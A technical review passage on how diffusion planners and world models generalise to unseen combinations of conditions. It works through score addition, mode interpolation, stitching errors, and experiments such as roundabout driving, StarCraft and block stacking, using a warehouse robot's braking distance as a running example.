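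By learning to predict the noise, a model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. At each noise level, the score equals minus the predicted noise divided by √(1 − α), and it points towards more probable trajectories. For example, if braking distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 m and standard deviation σ, the score at a distance x is (4 − x)/σ². This is positive below 4 m and negative above it, and its magnitude grows as x moves away from 4 m.

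To make a plan, the planner starts from pure noise. At each step it removes a little of the predicted noise and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. It also overwrites the first state in the table with the robot's current state, so the plan begins where the robot is. After the last step, the table holds a clean trajectory. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

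Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) changed this design in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* Their planner, the Decision Diffuser, generates only states, and a second network infers the action that leads from the first state to the next. With 100 denoising steps, each action took 1.26 seconds to compute. Starting from a partly noised copy of the previous plan reduced the steps to 20 and the time to 0.21 seconds, with minimal loss of performance.

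A request can steer the plan in two ways. Janner and colleagues train a separate network to predict the return of a noisy trajectory, and at each denoising step they shift the trajectory along the gradient of that prediction. Ajay and colleagues use classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate network. Their planner takes the request y as an input, but they blank it out in a quarter of the training cases, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a request. In use, they combine the two predictions:

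ε(x, ∅) + ω[ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the blank request. The part in brackets is the difference the request makes, and a weight ω above 1 exaggerates it. The experiments used weights between 1.2 and 1.8.

### Adding the scores of two requests

For several requests at once, Ajay and colleagues add one such difference for each. For "fast" and "heavy", the prediction becomes

ε(x, ∅) + ω[ε(x, fast) − ε(x, ∅)] + ω[ε(x, heavy) − ε(x, ∅)]

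Because the predicted noise is proportional to the score, this amounts to adding scores. With ω at 1, it corresponds to the distribution

p(x | fast, heavy) ∝ p(x | fast) · p(x | heavy) / p(x)

since a logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the two attributes are conditionally independent given the trajectory. This means that someone who can see the whole trajectory learns nothing more about the load from hearing that the run counts as fast. The formula has the same form as the one for additive energies, with the distribution of all recordings in place of "slow, light".

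Ajay and colleagues observed that the independence assumption need not hold strictly, as long as some trajectory satisfies all the requests. If none does, their planner produces incoherent behaviour. They also warned that the network that picks actions can make errors if the combined plan contains pairs of consecutive states unlike those in the training data.

The formula also requires the conditions to overlap. In one illustration, some recorded runs end inside a circle of radius 1 and others end outside a circle of radius 0.7. A run that ends in the ring between the circles could belong to either group, so both distributions can give it a positive probability.

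The warehouse recordings have no such overlap. For a fast run with a heavy crate, all three probabilities are zero, so this formula is undefined, just like the earlier one for a conditioned policy. The planner still produces a plan, but that plan depends on how the learned scores extend into regions without data.

### Why the average of two safe plans may be unsafe

Even if such a plan falls between two safe recorded behaviours, it can be unsafe. Errors in learned values tend to be lower between recordings than outside them, but suppose a pillar stands in the aisle, and operators passed it 1 m to the left of its centre half of the time and 1 m to the right otherwise. Both routes are safe, but their average goes into the pillar. A network that predicts a single position with the smallest squared error would learn this average.

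Diffusion models are attractive partly because they can represent both routes without averaging them. Write x for the distance to the right of the pillar's centre in metres, and suppose that the positions on each route vary with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m. The score of the recorded positions is then

(tanh(x/σ²) − x)/σ²

At 2 cm to the right of the centre, the score is about +94, which is a strong push to the right. At 2 cm to the left, it is −94. The score is zero at the centre, but the slightest deviation sends the plan to one side, so a planner with the exact score would almost never hit the pillar.

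Adding scores can bring the collision back. Suppose that all the fast runs passed on the left and all the runs with heavy crates passed on the right. The score for "fast" is −(x + 1)/σ² and the score for "heavy" is −(x − 1)/σ². Adding these and subtracting the score for all recordings gives

−(x + tanh(x/σ²))/σ²

This is negative to the right of the centre and positive to the left, so it pushes every plan into the pillar. All three scores are exact here, so a better network would not help. The formula favours positions that are at least slightly probable in both groups, and it favours the centre of the pillar most.

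### Samples between the modes of the data

A learned score can also produce samples unlike the training data when the model is given only one condition, or none. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell between the curves, where the true distribution has practically no probability and the training data had no examples. The researchers call this mode interpolation, a mode being a region where the data concentrate.

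They trace it to the abrupt change in the true score between two modes, such as the jump from −94 to +94 within 4 cm. A network learns a smoother version of this jump, so the learned score near the middle is too weak to move every sample out in time. When they used the true score instead, no samples fell in the gaps.

Fewer samples fell in the gaps between modes when the model had more training data, took more denoising steps or had modes further apart. With 25 clusters in a square grid, these samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. This suggests that a slim pillar with a route close by on each side would be riskier than a wide one.

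Interpolation can cause errors without visible blurring, so a faulty plan may look smooth. Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the pictures it generated had two of the same shape. The network had interpolated, in its internal representation, between pictures with a square in one position and pictures with a square in another. Similarly, a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers.

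Some bad samples can be detected during denoising. For samples in the gaps, the model's prediction of the final result kept changing late in the process. By filtering on this variation, Aithal and colleagues removed about 95% of the bad samples in their artificial datasets and kept at least 95% of the good ones. On the hand images, they removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones.

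Later work supports the explanation. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds that smoother learned scores put more samples between modes, and it proposes making the learned score change more sharply. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using the score's second derivatives to find where the score is uncertain and correct it there.

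But smoothing also produces results that people want. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studies the hypothesis that smoothing enables these models to create new data, and shows mathematically how a smoothed score places samples between training examples, mainly when those examples are spaced evenly along a line. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some interpolations give desired mixtures of attributes that the training data lack. Sharpening the score everywhere could therefore suppress useful new combinations along with impossible ones. The recorded positions alone do not show whether the gap between two routes contains a pillar or empty floor.

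### When parts of a plan disagree

The best-documented examples of such errors in planners come from stitching. To plan a route longer than any recording, some planners generate overlapping segments and average their scores where they overlap. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that if one segment heads for a mode at +1 and the next for a mode at −1, the two scores nearly cancel and the plan gets stuck near 0. If each of nine segments picked a side at random, all nine would agree in only one of 256 plans on average. Real segments agree more often because they influence each other during denoising.

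Lee and colleagues checked the plans that an earlier planner, CompDiffuser, made for a four-legged robot in a giant maze. Depending on the task, only 15% to 60% of the plans avoided going through walls. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), which introduced CompDiffuser, describes a similar failure in which one segment had to bridge a gap longer than any training trajectory and went through walls. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) and *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) also describe individually plausible segments that do not fit together.

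To reduce such errors, Lee and colleagues add noise to a draft plan, remove the noise and measure how much the plan has changed. A plausible plan barely changes, while a plan between two modes moves towards one of them. They steer the planner towards plans that change little and whose segments agree where they overlap. This raised the success rate in the giant maze from 67% to 89%. Without frequent replanning, CompDiffuser succeeded in only 29% of attempts, so replanning had hidden part of the original problem.

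These are all tests of stitching. For an order like "fast, heavy", the remedy could even do harm, because it favours plans that resemble the training data, and a fast run with a heavy crate does not, however well the robot carries it out.

Choosing among plans can make rare errors more frequent. Some planners generate many candidates and carry out the first action of the one with the highest predicted return. According to *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), these predictions do not explicitly account for whether the robot can carry out the first step. A path through the pillar is shorter than a path around it, so it may well have the highest predicted return. If one candidate in 100 goes through the pillar and the planner compares 64 candidates per decision, 47% of its decisions will include at least one such path.

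### Two errors in a case that can be calculated

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why adding scores can miss its target, which is the product of two conditional distributions divided by a base distribution, as in the formula for "fast" and "heavy". The first, "inference-time approximation error", arises because adding scores is correct for clean data but generally wrong for the noisy data at intermediate steps. The second, "score estimation error", arises because learned scores are poor where training data are thin, which may be where the target lies.

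They study both with two-dimensional bell curves centred on zero. The base distribution, N(0, I), has a variance of 1 in both directions. One condition, N(0, diag(10, 1)), raises the variance to 10 in the first direction only, and the other, N(0, diag(1, 10)), raises it to 10 in the second direction only. Multiplying bell curves adds their precisions (1 divided by the variance), and dividing subtracts them. The target's precision is therefore 1/10 + 1 − 1 = 1/10 in the first direction and 1 + 1/10 − 1 = 1/10 in the second, so the target is N(0, 10I), with a variance of 10 in both directions.

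Much of this target lies where the sources have little or no data. In about 12% of its samples, both coordinates are more than 3 away from zero, compared with fewer than 0.1% for any source. Because a bell curve never quite reaches zero, such samples are rare in the sources rather than unseen, so "fast, heavy" is a harder case.

Adding scores is exact in this example because each condition affects only one direction. Changing the base variance from 1 to 1.1 introduces an approximation error. In the first direction, the target's variance is then 1/(1/10 + 1 − 1/1.1) = 5.24. With α at 0.5, noise turns a variance v into 0.5v + 0.5, so the two conditions have variances of 5.5 and 1, and the base has 1.05. Adding the scores gives a precision of 1/5.5 + 1 − 1/1.05 = 0.229. The noisy target has a variance of 3.12, so its precision is 0.321. The added scores therefore pull samples towards the centre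 with 72% of the correct strength.

Soiffer and colleagues also derive that, for bell curves like these, denoising without adding fresh noise amounts to multiplying and dividing the variances instead of adding and subtracting the precisions. Here that gives a variance of 10 × 1/1.1 = 9.1 instead of 5.24. In other cases, the ratio between the two answers can be arbitrarily large.

Feynman-Kac correction can reduce the approximation error. It generates several samples, or particles, in parallel and uses the scores to calculate a weight for each. It then repeatedly copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The table shows the distance between the generated samples and the target, or roughly how far the samples would have to move to match it, using either exact scores or scores learned from 10,000 samples. For a target variance of 10, a model that put every sample at the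 centre would have a distance of 3.16.

| Base variance | Target variance | Exact scores | Exact, 256 particles | Learned scores | Learned, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| 1.1 | 5.24 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

When the target lies well inside the data, as in the first two rows, learned scores work nearly as well as exact ones. In the third row, learned scores increase the distance from 0.11 to 0.39, and the correction then raises it to 2.82. The correction changes nothing in this row when the scores are exact, because all the particles get the same weight. With learned scores, the weights differ only because of errors in the scores, and copying the particles with the highest weights amplifies those errors. Even with only four particles, the correction raises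 the distance to 1.18. In the last row, which contains both errors, the correction removes most of the approximation error if the scores are exact, but does far more harm than good if they are learned.

More training data reduced the distance only slowly. In the third row, the distance without correction was 0.97 with 100 samples, 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.39 with 10,000. With a separate network for each distribution, the distance at 10,000 samples was 0.76, so training one network on all the conditions seems to help. The correction did sometimes help outside the data, however. On a harder problem with several modes, it reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17 with 16 particles, but only to 2.67 with 256.

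Soiffer and colleagues also tested computer-generated pictures of rooms. When the training data had many rooms with both objects, the model usually combined a couch and a painting correctly, and the correction helped it combine a couch and a coffee table. When fewer than 2% of the rooms in each source had both objects, the couch and painting appeared together only occasionally, and the couch and table never did. Many of the pictures were warped, and the correction tended to make the warping worse.

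The missing pairs are weaker evidence of poor learned scores than they seem. In the proportions Soiffer and colleagues describe, 95% of the rooms in each condition contain only that condition's object, 95% of the rooms in the base are empty, and each other kind of room makes up 1.7%. The formula gives rooms with only a couch a weight of 0.95 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.95, and rooms with only the other object get the same weight. Rooms with both get 0.017 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.017, which is less than 1% of the total, although the researchers expected them to make up nearly all of it. The warping is better evidence of poor scores.

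One conjecture is that, in some settings, no technique applied after training can efficiently make an ordinary diffusion model produce the right samples. The conjecture is unproven, and the experiments covered only one way of weighting the distributions. If it is correct, fixing the problem requires changing the model's architecture or training.

Both of their errors are measured against the formula's target, which may itself be wrong. If braking distances follow bell curves of equal width, combining the exact scores gives the additive rule's 5 m at every noise level. Neither error occurs in this case, but the result is still wrong because the robot needs 8 m to stop.

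### When adding scores works

Adding scores is exact if the conditions are factorised, meaning that each condition changes only its own group of variables and the groups are independent of one another. Soiffer and colleagues adapt this requirement from earlier work by Bradley and others. A couch on the floor and a painting on the wall roughly meet it, but a couch and a coffee table do not, because placing one limits where the other can go. In the warehouse, the robot's speed and the colour of its warning light would qualify, but its speed and load would not, because both affect how it brakes.

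Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that a distribution has the required factorised structure exactly when its score is local in the corresponding way. A score is local here if its value at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few conditions relevant to that pixel. One can look for this locality inside a trained model.

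The experiments use CLEVR, a dataset of artificial scenes with simple objects. The models received a set of locations and drew an object at each one. They trained on pictures with one to three objects, so a request for more was a new combination of familiar locations. A model whose training labels marked every object could draw up to seven. Another model with the same architecture and training pictures, but labels that marked only one object per picture, could draw only two. Its score at a given pixel also depended on requested locations far from that pixel.

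Bradley then changed the failing model's architecture to force its score to be local, and kept the pictures and labels the same. The new model could draw up to nine objects. These limits are generous, because they count a number of objects as a success even if the model only sometimes gets it right. But since only the architecture changed, this is good evidence that locality caused the improvement.

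The repair worked because distant objects in these pictures are almost independent. Janner and colleagues built a different kind of locality into their planner, in which each denoising step uses only nearby moments of the plan. This helps with stitching, or joining parts of different training paths, and a planner trained only on straight paths could produce V-shaped ones. This kind of locality would not separate speed from load, because both affect the same movements at the same moments.

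The structure may also exist in a network's internal features when it is absent from the pixels. Bradley found little sign in SDXL, a large image model, that each pixel depended on only a few conditions, but did find evidence of such a pattern in the internal features. For braking, the logarithm of the distance would be a useful feature, but the three recorded combinations would not make a network learn it.

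### What training contributes

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of image model on unseen combinations. In one test, the models learned from face photographs covering four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model drew the missing combinations well, but MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing codes from a fixed list, did less well and produced some severely distorted faces.

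To find the reason, the researchers changed one component at a time. The image compression method and training the model to fill in hidden parts of a picture both made little difference in the end. The largest gain came from predicting continuous values instead of codes from a list. Adding a continuous training target to MaskGIT closed part of the gap.

The model also failed on several unseen combinations when the researchers left out each attribute's label 10% of the time during training, even though they gave it all the labels in the test. Replacing exact values with coarse categories made the results less stable. In the warehouse, logs that sometimes omit the load, or record it only as "light" or "heavy", could cause similar problems.

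These image studies help explain how a network combines conditions, but they do not measure agents. A picture is correct if the right things appear in it, whereas a plan must also obey the laws of physics, and replanning can sometimes correct a bad plan. Ajay and colleagues and Duan and colleagues report that agents have succeeded on unseen combinations. Diffusion planners usually predict continuous values, which is the favourable case in Farid and colleagues' comparison, but classifier-free guidance also leaves out labels during training. Ajay and colleagues blank out the whole request at once, which may be less harmful than leaving out single attributes. Developers could check this by training planners both ways and comparing them on combinations held out from the data.

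## What experiments with diffusion planners show

Duan and colleagues claim that a diffusion planner handles unseen combinations better than plain imitation, conservative Q-learning and agents that learn by trial and error. They also argue that wider exploration cannot solve the problem if the environment never produces the combination, so the policy has to generalise better. Ajay and colleagues claim that their planner can satisfy several constraints at once after training on one at a time. Both performance claims are about averages, and neither group claims any limit on how often a planner does something harmful. Duan and colleagues warn that testing their model in the real world without safety restrictions could be dangerous.

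### Mixed traffic at a roundabout

In Duan and colleagues' driving test, a simulated car had to get through a roundabout with four other vehicles. In training, these were either all cars or all bicycles. In the test, two were cars and two were bicycles. The cars were about six times as fast as the bicycles, so they called for different driving. The planner was conditioned on a label for each vehicle, and the unseen combination was in the car's surroundings rather than in a request.

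The planner learned by imitating 320,000 successful runs from two agents, one trained in car traffic and the other in bicycle traffic. Both agents were trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The table shows total crashes in the test and average reward. The large PPO agent is from Duan (2025), *Toward Fast and Generalizable Decision-Making with Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments.

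| Agent | Parameters | Crashes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner | 13.5 million | 20.0 | 8.81 |
| Large PPO | 27.8 million | 31.7 | 8.43 |
| PPO | 0.15 million | 36.0 | 8.19 |
| Large imitation network | 13.9 million | 37.3 | 7.71 |
| Small imitation network | 0.08 million | 37.7 | 7.50 |

Duan and colleagues say the planner had almost half the crashes of the other methods. It had 44% fewer crashes than the small PPO agent and 37% fewer than the large one.

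Neither model size nor training only on successes seems to explain the planner's advantage over imitation. The large imitation network had about as many parameters as the planner and imitated successful runs, but it crashed almost as often as the small network.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because the PPO agents in the table each had to learn both kinds of traffic, while the planner learned from two specialists. Some of the planner's advantage may come from the quality of those specialists.

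The diffusion planner also plans eight steps ahead, while the imitation networks predict only the next action. Looking ahead, as well as diffusion, may therefore account for part of the gain. Training a network without diffusion to predict the same eight steps would test this.

The test may also have been slightly easier than it sounds, because some of its observations were probably familiar from training. When both of the other cars are out of sight, the agent sees only two bicycles, which can also happen in all-bicycle traffic when the other two bicycles are hidden. This is an exception to Duan's argument that the test observations never match the training ones unless the agent can see no other vehicle.

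Duan and colleagues also found that conservative Q-learning predicted nearly the same values in mixed traffic as in familiar traffic, whether the run succeeded or failed, which they take as a sign of memorisation. The method's penalty applies only to actions in recorded states, so it need not lower the values for unfamiliar traffic. These values would have given no warning of a crash. The planner gives none either, since it produces a plan without estimating how well the plan will turn out.

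### New teams in StarCraft

Duan and colleagues also used StarCraft, a strategy game in which a team of units fights units controlled by the computer. There were three types of unit. In the harder test, the training teams had units of a single type and the test teams were random mixes. The researchers first had MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, control the whole team, then gave one unit to the planner and left the rest to MAPPO. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

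| Team size | MAPPO, familiar teams | MAPPO, new teams | One unit under the planner, new teams | Plain imitation, new teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 26 | 32 | 28 |
| 3 | 63 | 42 | 49 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 44 | 41 or 43 | 40 |

On new teams, MAPPO's success rate fell by a relative 55.2% with five units a side and 33.3% with three. Replacing one unit raised the rate by a relative 23.1% and 16.7%, respectively. Those gains were only 6 and 7 percentage points, and the teams still lost 68% and 51% of their battles. The gain with five units could easily be chance, because the reported standard errors are 5 points for MAPPO and 4 for the planner. The result with three units is more convincing, because both errors are 2 points.

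With two units a side, the planner brought no gain with either way of feeding in the unit types. Duan and colleagues suggest that new pairs cause MAPPO little trouble because there are few possible pairs and a unit whose partner dies is back in a familiar situation. This explanation is not very persuasive, because MAPPO's success fell by 31% with two units, almost as much as with three.

In the easier test, the training teams were random mixes and each test team had units of a single type. The planner raised success from 52% to 59% with three units and from 54% to 56% with five.

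The five-unit team performed worse when the planner controlled more than one unit. The researchers say this is because MAPPO's units had learned to cooperate with one another, while the planner had trained only with MAPPO units as partners. The experiment therefore supports adding one planner to a team whose other members already work together, but does not show that a team of planners could handle new combinations.

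Pimentel, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Conditioned Diffusion for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used planners for the whole team. Each unit sends messages to the units it can see, and the combined messages steer its plan. The researchers trained on 6 of the 20 possible teams with three units of one type and two of another, and tested on the other 14. They used recordings of 600 battles for each training team, not limited to the best ones.

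In each of the two main scenarios, the new planner beat every other method on 10 of the 14 unseen teams. Its average improvement in win rate ranged from 7.4% to 221.4%, depending on the scenario, the version of the planner and the method it was compared with. Relative gains like these are possible even when win rates are low, since going from 5% to 16% is an improvement of 220%. In a variant where the units' observations did not include their types, the planners won only 15% to 26% of battles with unseen teams. The best version won 42% with familiar teams and 25% with unseen ones in one scenario, and 34% and 26% in the other.

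All methods learned from the same recordings, but they did not have the same information during battles. The standard value-based methods allowed no communication between agents, two others let agents send messages to every teammate, and one version of an earlier diffusion planner had access to all the agents' information. The new planner beat them all on average, so extra information does not explain its lead. The value-based methods, including a multi-agent version of implicit Q-learning, came closest to it. They also beat the earlier diffusion planner, which suggests that diffusion alone is not enough to handle new teams well.

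### What the labels contribute

Another possible explanation for these gains is that the planners receive explicit labels for the parts of a combination. According to Duan, all the methods in the driving and StarCraft tests could get this information from their observations. The planner, however, has a separate input for it and uses cross-attention, which lets each part of the plan use the labels.

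When Duan tested the roundabout planner with random labels, crashes rose from 19.7 to 24.3 and reward fell from 8.81 to 8.1. The planner still kept about three quarters of its advantage in crashes over the large imitation network, so correct labels explain only part of that advantage. However, the planner could still observe each vehicle's speed, so the random labels didn't hide everything. Its reward fell below that of both PPO agents, so the labels matter for more than avoiding crashes.

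In StarCraft, the labels made a larger difference with three units a side. On new teams, success was 28% without a separate label input and 49% with cross-attention. On familiar teams, it was 40% and 61%. The labels added 21 points in both cases, so the drop from familiar to new teams stayed at 12 points. This suggests that the labels made the planner better in general but didn't specifically help it with new combinations.

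Cross-attention was not consistently better than attaching the labels to another input. Across the easier and harder tests with two, three and five units, it did better in two cases, the same in one and worse in three. In the harder five-unit test, it won 30% of battles, compared with 32% when the labels were attached to another input. The headline gain of 23.1% is based on the 32% figure, and would be 15.4% with cross-attention.

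The labels affect the plans. Duan and colleagues kept the starting state of a battle the same and changed only the unit types in the conditioning input. The predicted units clustered together when labeled as short-range types and attacked from a distance when labeled as long-range types.

The maze experiment is harder to interpret. The planner had to produce a complete path in one go, conditioned on three waypoints that divide the path into equal parts. Given a new combination of waypoints, it produced a path that followed them closely. A planner without waypoints handled familiar start and end points but failed on new ones. This shows that the first planner can follow new waypoints, but whoever chooses the waypoints has already solved part of the maze. The evidence also consists of example pictures, with no success rate.

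Pimentel and colleagues also tested their planner without unit types in the observations, and the results are further evidence that information about type matters. One version of the planner processed all messages in the same way. The others used separate parameters for different types of unit, so they still had some information about type. In one scenario, the first version won 15% of battles with unseen teams, and the best of the others won 26%. When the observations included unit types, the versions did not differ substantially.

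### What the theorem guarantees

Duan and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about the states that a diffusion model can generate. They assume that all states made of familiar elements, in both seen and unseen combinations, lie on a linear manifold, which is a flat surface inside the much larger space of everything the model could generate. If speed and load were the only elements, the surface could be a plane with the four combinations at the corners of a square.

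The theorem also assumes a well-trained model, in the sense that each denoising step pulls samples towards this surface and keeps movements along it separate from movements away from it. The probability density p that the model gives to a state s then satisfies

p(s) ≥ C · exp(−a²/(2σ₁²) − b²/(2σ₂²))

where a is the distance along the surface from the model's centre, b is the distance away from the surface, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how quickly the bound falls in each direction. For an unseen combination on the surface, b is zero, so the bound falls only with its distance from the centre.

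This guarantees a positive density for "fast, heavy", but the result is weak. A positive density was already expected, because each denoising step adds Gaussian noise, which can reach any point. The constant C can also be extremely small, because it contains a factor that depends on how unevenly each denoising step stretches distances along the surface. If the surface has ten dimensions and the largest stretch exceeds the smallest by 10% at each of 80 steps (the number used for the roundabout), this factor alone is about 10⁻³³.

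Duan and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on states made of familiar elements, because the lower bound on density falls quickly away from the surface. But the density can stay high where its lower bound is low. Showing that the model rarely generates impossible states would require an upper bound on their density.

Even such an upper bound would not make the planner safe. A state in which a car has just hit a bicycle is also made of familiar elements, so it can lie on the same surface as a safe state. The theorem does not compare the two states or bound the rate of bad actions. In the warehouse, it would apply equally to a plan that starts braking 8 m before the shelf and one that starts 4 m before it.

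The researchers acknowledge that their trained model may not satisfy the assumptions. A two-dimensional maze fits the linear surface naturally, but more complex environments may not. An earlier version of the argument, in Duan's thesis, proves only that the model has a nonzero probability of generating an unseen combination. Duan notes that this probability can be extremely close to zero far from the training examples.

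### Combining constraints and skills

Ajay and colleagues tested their method of adding scores on a simulated robot arm that stacks four blocks. The planner learned from 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with one constraint, such as "block 1 above block 2". In the test, it had to satisfy a chain of constraints, such as block 1 above block 2 and block 2 above block 3. It succeeded in 60.3% of attempts at stacking and 67.2% of attempts at rearranging existing stacks, compared with 58.0% and 62.7% for single constraints.

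Combining the constraints did not make the planner less reliable, but the planner still failed in roughly a third to two fifths of attempts. Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning scored zero, and they consistently failed to stack or rearrange the blocks, so their scores don't show how well they combine constraints.

It is also unclear how new the physical arrangements were. Any tower of three blocks satisfies three height constraints at once, even if its label mentions only one. If the demonstrations included such towers, only the request was new, and the training data would have the overlap between conditions that adding scores requires, which the warehouse recordings lack.

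In a second experiment, Ajay and colleagues trained the planner on three gaits of a four-legged robot, with 2,500 demonstrations of each. They then asked for bounding and pacing together, and used a classifier to identify the gait at each moment of 1,000 generated trajectories. The classifier detected one of the two gaits 38.5% of the time and the other 60.1% of the time, though the paper's text and table differ on which gait had which percentage.

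The robot mostly alternated between the two gaits, so its behavior is closer to stitching than to an unseen combination. The classifier also had labels for only the three gaits in the demonstrations, so it would have given one of those labels even to a movement that would make the robot fall over.

### More obstacles than in training

*Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest success rates. Its planner takes the position of each obstacle as input and finds a path around them. When there are more obstacles than in training, it splits them into groups of the size used in training, computes a score for each group and adds the scores. For example, a planner trained on four obstacles could handle six by treating them as two overlapping groups of four.

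The experiments used a point moving in a maze, a robot arm, and two arms working side by side. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The "single score" column shows results for a diffusion planner that takes in all the obstacles at once. BIT* is a classical search algorithm that needs no training.

| Task | Obstacles in training | Obstacles in test | Added scores | Single score | BIT* |
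|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 6 | 10 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| One arm | 4 | 7 | 93.4 | 82.8 | 92.0 |
| Two arms | 5 | 9 | 87.8 | 58.1 | 44.0 |

With twelve obstacles in the maze, the single-score planner's success rate fell to 64.0%. Both diffusion planners had the same information about the obstacles, so this is good evidence that adding scores helped. Training directly on mazes with various numbers of obstacles did slightly better than adding scores, solving 99.9% of mazes with ten, but it requires training examples with the larger numbers of obstacles. BIT* solved nearly all the mazes but was slower, and its low score with two arms was partly due to a limit of five seconds per problem.

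Adding scores suits obstacles especially well because a path is safe if it misses every obstacle, and a new obstacle does not change whether the path hits an old one. Luo and colleagues show that adding scores targets the right paths if the training data are spread evenly over all the paths that satisfy each condition. In the warehouse, by contrast, a heavier load changes what counts as a safe speed. The roundabout may be closer to the obstacle case, because a car that avoids each of the other vehicles avoids all of them.

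The success rates also depend on checking the plans. The planner generates 20 candidates for each problem, tests them for collisions and selects one that passes. If each candidate had a 20% chance of being safe, independently of the others, at least one of the 20 would be safe 98.8% of the time. For the robot arms, if no candidate passes, the planner adds a little noise to a plan, removes the noise and replaces the sections that had collisions, up to five times. In a separate test of this repair step with two arms and a familiar number of obstacles, about 47% of plans were collision-free before repair and 81% after up to ten attempts.

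Checking plans for collisions before moving makes a failure much less dangerous. If the check is accurate, the robot can stay still when no plan passes, so the 12.2% of two-arm problems that the planner failed to solve need not lead to any collisions. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the agent carried out the first action of its plan without such a check, and its failures included crashes in the simulation.

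A collision check must predict what will happen if the robot follows the plan. For fixed obstacles, their positions and the robot's shape are enough. For the fast, heavy delivery, the check would also need the right braking distance. If it used 5 m, it would pass a plan that sends the robot into the shelf.

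## Learned models of the environment at unseen combinations

The braking distance for such a check could come from a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines one common kind as a probability p(o′|h,a), where h is the history, a is the current action and o′ is the next observation. To plan with such a model, an agent proposes many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one whose predicted outcome best fits the request.

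The request doesn't have to be an input to the learned network. It only determines how the planner scores the predicted outcomes, so the planner can handle a request that nobody demonstrated. For "fast, heavy", it would look for commands that bring the heavy crate to the shelf quickly and stop the robot in time. But the model's own input is then an unseen combination. It has to predict what the brakes do to a fast robot with a heavy crate, and no recording shows that.

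### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Write T(s′|s,a) for the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π(a|s) for the recorded behaviour. In the recordings, s′ then follows s with probability

T^π(s′|s) = ∫ T(s′|s,a) π(a|s) da

This is an average over the actions the operators took, so it no longer depends on any particular action. If experts always take the same action π(s) in a given state, a model can predict the usual next state regardless of the action it is given. *AnyGoal* shows that, in an environment without randomness, the predictor T̂(s,a) = T(s,π(s)) has zero error on such recordings even though it ignores a.

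Suppose operators with the heavy crate always started braking 2 m before the shelf. A model could learn that a robot at that spot stops at the shelf. If the planner tries "accelerate" at the same spot, the model still predicts a safe stop, and the planner may choose to accelerate because it seems to save time.

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes this bias towards success in video models trained on nearly expert data. It also points out that the more a task depends on the exact action, the less experts can vary what they do. Recordings therefore contain the least information about mistakes on the tasks where mistakes matter most.

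The main example in *AnyGoal* is Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target position. The experts usually move the agent towards the block when it is far away. In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. The surface, block and controls are the same, and moving across an empty surface should be easier than pushing. Yet LeWorldModel, a recent world model that learns from images, succeeded in 85% of attempts on Push-T and only 27% on Avoid-T.

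### The tasks and the checks on them

*AnyGoal* has eight such variants of four base tasks, with 400 recorded episodes for each variant.

| Base task | Variants with free movement | Variants with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | None |
| Push-T: push the block into place | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the target to form a plus; Anti-goal: push the block away from the target |
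| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move around the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

The researchers checked that each factor in a variant, such as the block's position or the action, takes values familiar from training. At least 99% of the factor's values must lie within the range of the training data (they skip this check for angles that wrap around). At least 95% must fall within the distance of the training average that contains 99% of the training values. At least 95% must also lie where the training data are at least as dense as at the cutoff for their sparsest 1%. Every factor in all eight variants passed.

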